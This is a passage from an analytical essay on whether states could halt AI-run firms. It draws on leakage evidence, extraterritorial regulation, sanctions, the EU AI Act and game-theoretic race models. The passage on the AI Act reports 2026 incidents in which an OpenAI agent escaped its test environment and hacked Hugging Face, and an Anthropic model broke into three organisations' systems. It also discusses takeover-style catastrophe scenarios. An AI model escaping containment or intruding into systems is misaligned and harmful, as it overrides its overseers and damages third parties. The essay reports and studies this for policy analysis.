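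Later studies found clearer effects, but no mass relocation of industry. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), by Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, examined American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986 and found that the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), by Rema Hanna, found that stricter air-quality rules led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and their foreign output by about 9 per cent.

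The battery-recycling industry moved more visibly. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, 2022) found that airborne lead fell sharply near the American plants, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and Mexican recyclers increased production. The health of newborns within two miles of the Mexican plants got worse.

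These cases do not show that dirty industry generally moves abroad. *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing* (Levinson, 2009) found that cleaner technology explained most of the fall in pollution from American factories, and imports only a small part. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier suggested three reasons: pollution control is a small part of total costs for most industries, most trade is between rich countries with similar rules, and some of the dirtiest industries are hard to move.

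The point about small costs does not apply to a halt, because an owner who has to close a factory can't pay a little more and stay.

### Estimates of carbon leakage

The closest thing to a measured leakage rate comes from climate policy, where carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad as a share of the cut at home.

Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion's *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014) combined estimates from 25 studies and found average carbon leakage of 14 per cent. Most estimates were between 5 and 25 per cent, and the average fell to 6 per cent with a border charge on the carbon in imports. These figures come from economic models, and studies of what companies did have often found less leakage. For instance, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan's *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*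 (2019) found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had moved production abroad. However, Europe gave many exposed industries free emission permits, so they had little reason to leave.

Some estimates are far higher. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), found that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cut their own emissions by about 7 per cent. Emissions from everything they consumed, including imports, did not fall, which suggests that imports cancelled out the cut. Mustafa Babiker's *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (2005) gives a leakage rate of up to 130 per cent in a version of its model where buyers treat foreign and domestic goods as interchangeable and production gets cheaper as it expands. At that rate, a cut by rich countries would raise the world's emissions.

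Most estimates are well below 100 per cent, so a country that acts alone usually achieves something. How far this applies to AI-run firms depends on the industry. Steel from different mills is fairly interchangeable, but a foreign mill can't quickly double its output. An AI-run accounting firm could come much closer to Babiker's worst case. Its customers could switch to a foreign rival within days, and the rival could serve them by running more copies of the same software if it had enough chips.

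In the models, leakage also happens through fuel prices, even if no company moves or takes over another's customers. When one group of countries burns less oil and coal, world prices fall, and other countries burn more. A halt could affect chip prices in the same way. If a state closed AI-run firms that had been buying a large share of the world's chips, chips would become cheaper and easier to get for the remaining AI-run firms.

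### Whether partial success is enough

A climate policy with a leakage rate of 14 per cent still achieves 86 per cent of its intended benefit, and that is worth having because every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces warming a little.

A halt to an AI-run economy might not work like that, because the activity that remains keeps growing. For example, a state that hosts 40 per cent of the world's AI-run activity might close all of it while firms elsewhere carry on.

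| Leakage | Share of world activity removed | Time to regain the old total at 50% growth a year | At 5% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 14% | 34.4% | 1.0 year | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 20% | 0.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 100% | 0% | None | None |

At the faster rate, even a halt with no leakage causes a delay of only about 15 months, and cutting leakage from 50 to 14 per cent adds less than half a year. The maximum delay depends on the halting state's share of the world total and the growth rate elsewhere. If AI-run firms grew only as fast as an ordinary industry, the same halt could cause a delay of most of a decade.

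A year or so could be enough to negotiate with the remaining states or to find out whether the firms are as dangerous as they look.

If the harm is local, a halt could end it at home even if leakage were 100 per cent. The harm would move to the country that took in the firms, as it did to Mexico after the American lead rule.

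## How far a state's rules reach firms abroad

A state that has closed its own AI-run firms keeps some power over the foreign ones that take their place. Many of them will want to sell to its people, use its banks or call at its ports, and it can refuse them access unless they meet its conditions. Goldsmith and Wu showed states using such pressure on internet companies with assets or partners in their territory. The pressure sometimes also changes what a company does in countries where the state has no authority.

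### The California and Brussels effects

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel explained why trade between places with different rules does not always push them all toward the weakest rules. His best-known example was cars. Federal law let California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they wanted to keep selling there. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level and let the state go further. By 1994, twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's newest limits. Vogel called this spread of stricter rules the "California effect". Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule may support it elsewhere, because it burdens competitors that have not.

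Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union regulates firms worldwide without a treaty or other governments' consent. A foreign company has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and it often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because their own exporters already comply and lobby for the same rules at home.

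In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives five conditions for a state's rules to reach firms abroad. The regulator needs a large consumer market, institutions able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. It has to regulate something that can't move away. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to follow different rules in different places.

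The United States, the EU and China all have markets large enough to matter to AI-run firms that sell to consumers. Enforcement would be harder, because steel from an AI-run mill looks like any other steel. Officials couldn't test the product, as an inspector can measure a car's exhaust, and would have to find out who makes the decisions at a plant in another country. A state that has already closed its own AI-run firms clearly has some political will, but it would have to sustain it as imports became scarcer and prices rose.

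Bradford's condition about movement favours a state that regulates sales to consumers, because consumers stay where they are while capital can leave. Bradford thinks this is why European consumer rules have spread further than American financial ones. But if an AI-run steelmaker's main customers are AI-run construction and machinery firms, those customers can relocate too, so the state may lose this advantage.

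The last condition, which concerns whether a company can treat one market separately, may or may not hold for AI. In June Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not single out foreign users. Other AI companies have found it easy to treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, and Apple delayed its AI features there, both citing European regulation.

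A halt would also require much more of firms than most of the rules Bradford studied. A carmaker can comply by fitting a cleaner engine, but an AI-run firm would have to put people back in charge and might lose the advantage it was built on. Suppose such a firm makes a profit of 100, 20 of it from the halting state's market, and returning to human management would cut its profit by 30 per cent in any market where it did so.

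| The firm's choice | Profit left |
|---|---|
| Put people in charge everywhere | 70 |
| Leave the market | 80 |
| Put people in charge only of the branch that serves the market | 94, less the cost of splitting the firm |

The firm splits if it can do so cheaply. If splitting is too expensive, it leaves the market. It would stay and give up AI management everywhere only if that market supplied more than 30 per cent of its profit.

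### Port inspections and flags of convenience

Shipowners have long done what LoPucki expects of algorithmic entities. They register ships in countries with which they may have no other connection, under a "flag of convenience", to get lower taxes or lighter rules. Many also put each ship in its own subsidiary and change its flag again for the last voyage to the scrapyard. The economist Guillaume Vuillemey finds that avoiding rules and liability is a dominant motive for these arrangements.

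A cargo ship needs ports, and the state that controls a port can inspect any ship that enters it. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), which now has 27 active members, including Canada. Their inspectors check ships against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and ban repeat offenders. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025. It also ranks flag states by how often inspectors detain their ships.

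| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

*Rates calculated from the Paris MoU's figures.*

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are the largest flags of convenience, and all three are on the white list of best performers. Inspectors board low-risk ships less often, and a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on that list. This gives a registry that wants customers a reason to turn away the worst ships. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre concluded that competition had led flags of convenience to adopt moderate standards instead of the lowest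 ones.

Inspections also seem to improve individual ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 874 repeat inspections from Swedish records and found 63 per cent fewer deficiencies the second time. Some of that drop may be chance, since a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better later. Coverage is also incomplete. Researchers told TradeWinds that more than 70 per cent of the vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year.

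Russia's "shadow fleet" avoids the Paris MoU's regular inspections by staying out of European ports. Its ageing tankers, with obscure owners, pass through European waters carrying Russian oil to buyers outside Europe. In September 2026, tankers already under sanctions carried 67 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026).

European states have started boarding these tankers at sea, especially those flying the flag of a country that never registered them. The boardings have helped cut the number under false flags from 120 to 48. But many owners then switched to the Russian flag. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) cites a count of 107 tankers that have done so since the start of 2025, and Russian warships have begun to escort some of the fleet. Unlike Comoros, a large hold-out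 state can send warships to protect tankers, and it could protect AI-run firms in a similar way.

Port inspectors also enforce conventions that most flag states have signed, an advantage that a state ordering a halt would lack. A shipowner can satisfy inspectors by fixing a fault, such as defective fire doors, and then sail on, but no such fix would let an AI-run firm keep operating under a halt.

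### Europe's carbon charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is a closer model for a halt, because the charge depends on how foreign firms make a product. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report the emissions involved, but they owe money on covered goods brought in since 1 January 2026 and will buy the first certificates in February 2027. The charge starts low and rises until 2034, as the EU withdraws free emission permits from its own producers. At that point, if permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, steel whose production emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal would cost an importer an extra €160 a tonne.

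The EU collects its carbon charge from importers at the customs border, so it never has to fine a mill in India. The mill still has a reason to disclose its emissions. If it provides verified figures, the importer pays for the mill's actual emissions; otherwise, the importer pays according to a default value that the EU deliberately sets high. A state trying to halt an AI-run economy could likewise treat goods from certain countries as AI-made until the producer proved otherwise. American customs officers have applied a similar presumption of forced labour to goods from Xinjiang since 2022.

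Importers can deduct from the EU's carbon border charge any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. As with the global minimum tax, this lets a foreign government collect money that would otherwise go abroad. Turkey, India and Brazil have all passed laws creating their own carbon markets since the EU proposed the charge in 2021, though they had other reasons as well. It is too early to measure how far the charge has reduced carbon leakage.

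Producers can also meet the rule by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and the rest elsewhere. This would be a serious problem for a halt. If AI-run mills abroad make 300 tonnes of steel and human-run mills make 700, a halting state that imports 200 tonnes can ban AI-made steel and buy all 200 from the human-run mills. The customers it displaces then switch to the AI-run mills, which still make 300 tonnes. The ban necessarily reduces AI-run production only if the state wants to import more than 700 tonnes, the whole output of the human-run mills.

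Many producers export little to Europe. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, more than half the world's total. It exported only about 110 million tonnes in 2024, a small part of it to the EU. A European rule has little direct effect on a Chinese mill that supplies Chinese builders.

### Dollar payments and foreign banks

Companies in different countries often pay each other in dollars even when neither is American. To make such a payment, a foreign bank usually needs an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account. The US government can have that account closed or punish the foreign bank for misusing it. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

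"Secondary" sanctions go further by threatening foreign banks and companies that deal with a sanctioned country, even if no dollars or Americans are involved. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments told their companies not to comply. Large ones such as the oil company Total left Iran anyway. France, Germany and Britain set up a channel for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

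Sanctions have worked less well on banks that had little American business to lose. Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank owned by a state oil company, kept handling Iranian payments after the United States cut it off in 2012. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million in 2020, but recovered to around 1.5 million by 2024, nearly all of it going to China. In December 2023, Washington threatened banks that financed Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks then refused Russian payments, and Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier. But traders found smaller banks and other routes, and exports for the whole of 2024 rose slightly.

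Getting banks to obey is also easier than changing what a government does. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged that 34 per cent of 204 sanctions episodes were at least partly successful. A halt aimed at foreign firms could succeed more often, because it would need to cut off the firms' payments but would not have to win over their government. A firm that bought ore and electricity from human-run companies would have trouble surviving without a bank.

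Some software is hard for a state to stop. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Many companies stopped dealing with it, but the programs kept running because nobody could switch them off. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the programs that no one could alter, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. AI-run firms could pay one another through programs like these, or keep a shared record of who owes what. They would still need ordinary money to buy from people who refused to use these systems.

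### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most direct test so far of how far a state's rules reach firms abroad. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It also applies to some firms with no European office if people in the EU use their AI systems' output, so an AI-run consultancy could not escape the Act just by serving European clients from abroad.

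Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information about the most advanced models, evaluate them and require companies to reduce their risks. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can hope to collect such a sum because Alphabet has staff, customers and money in Europe.

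The first cases concern two incidents in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

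The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption includes testing. Staffing is another constraint. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Europe has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In June the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Another was competitiveness. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Cyprus's deputy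 minister for European affairs calling the change "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union".

These rules matter more to AI-run firms than the rules for models do, because they cover software that hires and manages workers and require its makers to design it so that people can oversee it. Luna, the agent that hired two people for Andon Labs' shop, would probably count as high-risk in Europe. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought that companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply European rules in other markets. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems.

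The postponement does not show that Europe would abandon a halt. The Commission's powers over models took effect on schedule, and the same amendment banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. But an AI-run sector growing by 50 per cent a year would be about 70 per cent larger after a 16-month delay.

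### When AI-run firms no longer need the market

A state may be able to put pressure on AI-run firms abroad through their customers, even if those firms trade mainly with one another. Most ordinary trade is also between companies, yet a mine that sells only to steelmakers still depends on the people who buy cars and flats. A state that banned cars made from the mine's ore would therefore put pressure on the mine. AI-run firms escape that pressure when they can put most of their output into their own growth, by building more mines, power stations and robots. At present, only about a quarter of the world's output goes into investment of any kind.

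The table below follows a hypothetical AI-run sector as it grows. It assumes that the states joining a halt have a third of the world's consumers, that profits are proportional to sales, and that firms can't split themselves in two. Returning to human management becomes more expensive as AI gets better at the job.

| Stage | Output reinvested | Output sold to people in the halting states | Profit lost by returning to human management | The firm's better choice |
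|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, consultancies and single factories | 10% | 30% | 10% | Comply |
| Whole supply chains run by AI | 40% | 20% | 30% | Leave the market |
| Robots, power and machinery made within the sector | 85% | 5% | 60% | Leave the market |

On these numbers, the threat of exclusion no longer changes how firms are run from the second stage, even though they still sell 60 per cent of their output to people and exclusion would reduce their sales by a fifth and slow their growth. By the third stage, which resembles Critch's production web once robot manufacturers have joined it, exclusion would barely affect them. A state could then hurt them only by denying them something they couldn't make themselves, most likely advanced chips.

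A market-access rule would therefore have to be in force during the first stage, when AI-run firms are still mostly shops and consultancies, with a few factories. The EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to withdraw a model from its market in August 2026, more than five years later. In the fastest version of Critch's story, the whole sequence takes about two years.

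## What a rival state would gain by refusing to halt

A large state that refuses to join a halt can keep its AI-run firms going without much help from foreign customers or banks. Whether it would choose to do so depends on how much it expects to gain and how dangerous it thinks the firms are. A game between two states shows how those beliefs interact.

### A game between two states

Two states of equal size each decide whether to halt their AI-run firms or let them run, without knowing what the other will do. If both halt, each scores 0, and all other results are gains or losses relative to that.

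| This state's choice | If the other state halts | If the other state runs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −*D* − *qL* |
| Run | *G* − *qL* | *B* − *rL* |

*G* is what a state gains by running alone, *D* is what a lone halter loses by falling behind, and *B* is what each state gains if both run. *L* is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, such as the ending of Critch's story, and it falls on both states whichever one caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is *q* if one state runs and *r* if both do. (These letters have nothing to do with those in the earlier inequality.)

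Suppose *G* and *D* are both 10, *B* is 5 and *L* is 100, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as falling behind. Changing only the two probabilities produces three different games.

| *q* and *r* | Run while the other halts | Halt while the other runs | Both run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 10 − 5 = 5 | −10 − 5 = −15 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% and 30% | 10 − 20 = −10 | −10 − 20 = −30 | 5 − 30 = −25 | Assurance game |
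| 20% and 40% | 10 − 20 = −10 | −10 − 20 = −30 | 5 − 40 = −35 | Halting is best even alone |

At 5 and 8 per cent, a state does better by running whether its rival halts (5 rather than 0) or runs (−3 rather than −15). So both run and each ends up with −3, when both could have had 0 by halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people mean when they say that no state would stop first.

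At 20 and 30 per cent, a state loses 10 by running alone, so it will halt if it trusts its rival to halt. If it expects the rival to run, it will run too, because it would lose 25 by running and 30 by halting alone. This is an assurance game, in which both states halting and both states running are stable outcomes.

If *r* rises to 40 per cent, a state halts regardless of what its rival does. It still loses 30 if it halts alone, but it would lose 35 if it refused along with its rival.

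The economic stakes are the same in all three rows, so two governments could agree on what AI-run firms are worth and still act differently, because they disagree about the danger.

### How beliefs about danger change the game

If its rival halts, a state should halt too when *qL* is greater than *G*, which with these stakes means when *q* is above 10 per cent. If its rival runs, a state should halt only when (*r* − *q*)*L* is greater than *B* + *D*, which means when its own firms would add more than 15 percentage points to the risk.

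A government can be too pessimistic to halt alone, because it thinks its rival's firms will cause a catastrophe anyway. Suppose it thinks catastrophe is 90 per cent likely if one state refuses to halt and 95 per cent likely if both do. Halting alone gives it a payoff of −100 and refusing gives it −90, so it refuses, although it expects catastrophe either way.

If *q* is 5 per cent and *r* is 25 per cent, the states are playing the game of "chicken". Each would like to run while its rival halts, which gives it 5. But if the rival is certain to run, a state would rather halt and lose 15 than run and lose 20. Each side therefore has a reason to look determined to run, in the hope that the other will halt.

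Bessent's remarks about China in effect give *D* an enormous value. If *D* were 100, no probability of catastrophe could make a lone halt worthwhile. But *D* does not affect a state's choice when its rival halts, so even a government that dreads falling behind could want a joint halt. Trump's remark that whoever wins in AI wins altogether implies an enormous *G* as well, which counts against a joint halt.

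In the assurance game, a joint halt needs the most trust when the danger is only just large enough to make it attractive. At 20 and 30 per cent, a state should halt if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. At 12 and 20 per cent, which is still an assurance game, it should halt only if it thinks that chance is more than 78 per cent.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks, and one sceptic is enough to keep both states running. A government that puts the risks at 5 and 8 per cent will run. Its rival may put them at 20 and 30 per cent, but will prefer to run once it sees that the first is going to. This could easily happen if Eric Xu is right that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report. Other states could persuade the sceptic that the danger is greater, or make running alone less rewarding. At a 5 per cent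 risk, cutting *G* from 10 to below 5 would turn the sceptic's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Earlier models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no team can stop and each chooses only how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

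Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. In the model, if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each takes a precaution level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67 per cent, because a team with a close competitor knows it must cut corners to win. With no information, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk from 50 to 80 per cent, while halving the enmity between two teams would reduce it to zero.

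The finding that more information makes a race more dangerous concerns information about how capable each team is. It does not count against a state inspecting its rival's factories to check that they have stopped.

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues also give a reason for *r* to exceed *q*. In their model, a team with no competitors has no reason to skimp on safety, so all the danger comes from the race. Applied directly to states, the model would make *q* zero and produce a game of chicken. But a single state can contain thousands of competing AI-run firms, as in Critch's story, so one state running alone could still be very dangerous.

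The largest difference from the game above is that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. In their model two states either race to build superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause, and one of them starts ahead. Depending on how bad they think losing control would be, four situations can arise:

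- **Preemption:** both race, mostly when they are nearly level and fear being overtaken more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together, but neither wants to be the only one. This is the assurance game.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause, because racing looks too dangerous whatever the other does.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the state behind it races, seeing a chance to overtake.

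Edward Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a stable pause, but that it is growing as experts and the public become more worried. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. That figure does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is, still less how likely the US or Chinese government thinks it is.

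Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In its example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about avoiding them, it should build, but it should hold back once it thinks the chance of China building is below 10 per cent.

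These papers concern a development pause, and *G* and *D* could be very different for a halt.

### How fast a hold-out would pull ahead

Suppose two economies start at the same size. The halting state grows by 2 per cent a year, about the usual rate for rich countries, while the hold-out's AI-run firms raise its growth to 20 per cent. If both states start out spending 3 per cent of their output on their armed forces and the hold-out keeps to that share, the halting state would have to spend a growing share of its output to match its rival.

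| Length of the halt | Hold-out's economy, compared with the halting state's | Military spending needed to match the hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 3.5% of output |
| 3 years | 1.6 times | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 2.3 times | 6.8% |
| 10 years | 5.1 times | 15.2% |

The figure is within the range that the United States spent during the Cold War. A rich country could afford it for three years, but few could sustain it for ten. So *D* depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. In the assurance game with 20 and 30 per cent, halting alone becomes the best choice once *D* falls below 5, half the value assumed there. A short halt might bring *D* below 5, though it might also do less to prevent a catastrophe.

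The outcome also depends on the relative size of the two economies at the start. If the halting state's were twice as large, the hold-out would need a little over four years to catch up. If the two were equal, but AI-run firms supplied a fifth of the halting state's output and nothing replaced them, closing those firms would immediately make the hold-out's economy 1.25 times as large as the halting state's, and about twice as large after three years. This is another reason why an early halt would do less economic damage than a late one.

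Growth of 20 per cent is only an assumption, and no large economy has kept it up for a decade. China averaged about 10 per cent a year during its long boom. At that rate the hold-out would be 1.3 times larger after three years and 2.1 times larger after ten. A government that took the danger seriously might well accept that.

The comparison also doesn't cover what happens after the halt. If both economies then grow at 20 per cent, the rival's stays 1.6 times larger. The halting state might instead catch up by copying what its rival has learned, or the gap might keep widening because the larger economy grows faster.

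### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. A country has a "decisive economic advantage" if its lead reinforces itself, so that the country behind cannot restore the balance through its own policies soon enough to matter. Sytsma claims only that the leading country would have the resources to try to dictate to others, not that it could succeed.

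The model follows a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. A lead can grow in several ways:

- Better AI may speed up research on still better AI, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.
- Using AI more widely may produce experience that improves it, which makes it worth using more widely still.
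- Higher income may pay for more chips and data centres, which allow the country to use more AI and earn more.

Working against these are the spread of technology, which lets the follower copy, and the decay of advantages over time.

Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Each covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. In about a fifth of the simulations, the gap between the two sides shrank towards zero. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the head start and how quickly investors responded. In the rest, the leader's advantage grew slowly, to an average of about 30 per cent after 20 years.

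To reach a 100-fold gap after 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The growth rates in the table above would produce a gap of about 26-fold.

These percentages are simulation results, which Sytsma does not offer as forecasts. They depend mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens, as it did in 96 per cent of the simulations with a 100-fold gap. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, and any value above zero counts as an explosion, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed one from the start. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, a decisive advantage is much less likely than the headline figures suggest.

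Sytsma also tested measures taken once the leader was five times richer, a lead that takes about ten years to build at annual growth of 20 per cent against 2 per cent. One package combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength, it prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier helped more than acting forcefully later.

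The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, although Sytsma found that relaxing this assumption would affect when a decisive lead could emerge more than whether one could. The model also leaves out any loss of control over AI, which amounts to setting *L* to zero in the two-state game. Its estimates of *G* and *D* can therefore show that falling behind would be harmful, but not that running is worth the risk. The follower in the model keeps using AI as widely as it can, so a state that had closed its AI-run firms would fall behind faster than that follower does.

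### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme version of *G* in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that growth could stop being steady once AI and robots do all the work. A country could then spend its output on making more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger.

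To illustrate this, Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets the pace. If *k* is 0.001, an economy of 60 starts by growing at 6 per cent a year and an economy of 40 at 4 per cent. After 15 years they have reached 600 and 100. A lead of one and a half times has become a lead of six, with both following the same equation. (The larger economy would become infinite before year 17, so the equation can only describe part of the process.)

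One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the rest of the world could act as a single larger economy and outgrow the leader instead. To avoid this, a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks a rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

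No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a country could accept that if growth were fast enough to make up the loss within a few years. Members of a bloc might also worry that a majority of them would later cut off trade with the rest, though a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

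Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious problem for the argument. Countries that are behind can copy technology, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign customers, such as German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany. The leading country could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort that hurt its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest if it made that effort, but does not know whether it would.

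A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected much less copying, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees know the secrets and foreign spies have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of some years, or possibly months, could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

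A halt by other states would make it easier for the hold-out to overtake them. Davidson's condition of more than half of world output applies when all countries have and use the same technology. If the others have closed their AI-run firms, the hold-out is competing with ordinary economies. If it grew at 20 per cent a year and they grew at 2, a country with a tenth of world output would overtake all the others combined in about 13 and a half years. However, it might not sustain that rate without the other states' chips, machines and raw materials, which they would have strong reason to withhold.

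### When wealth becomes military strength

Having five times the output of its rival would not by itself allow a hold-out to conquer or blackmail a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the disagreement over whether advanced AI would make this possible. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

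If Fearon is right, there is a limit to how bad *D* can get for a state with nuclear weapons. Such a state would lose influence and markets but could still deter an attack. If the others are right, a state that halted might lose its deterrent within a few years, and *D* could approach *L*. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would have more to fear in either case.

Matthew Rendall and colleagues add that racing carries military dangers. Governments could hand more decisions to machines, including decisions about nuclear weapons, and each side could misjudge the balance of power because AI is much harder to count than missiles. A state that expected its rival to pull ahead might be tempted to attack first. If these risks are mostly absent when both states halt, they count against racing. But the balance can also shift quickly when only one state halts, so halting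 alone would not necessarily avoid a war.

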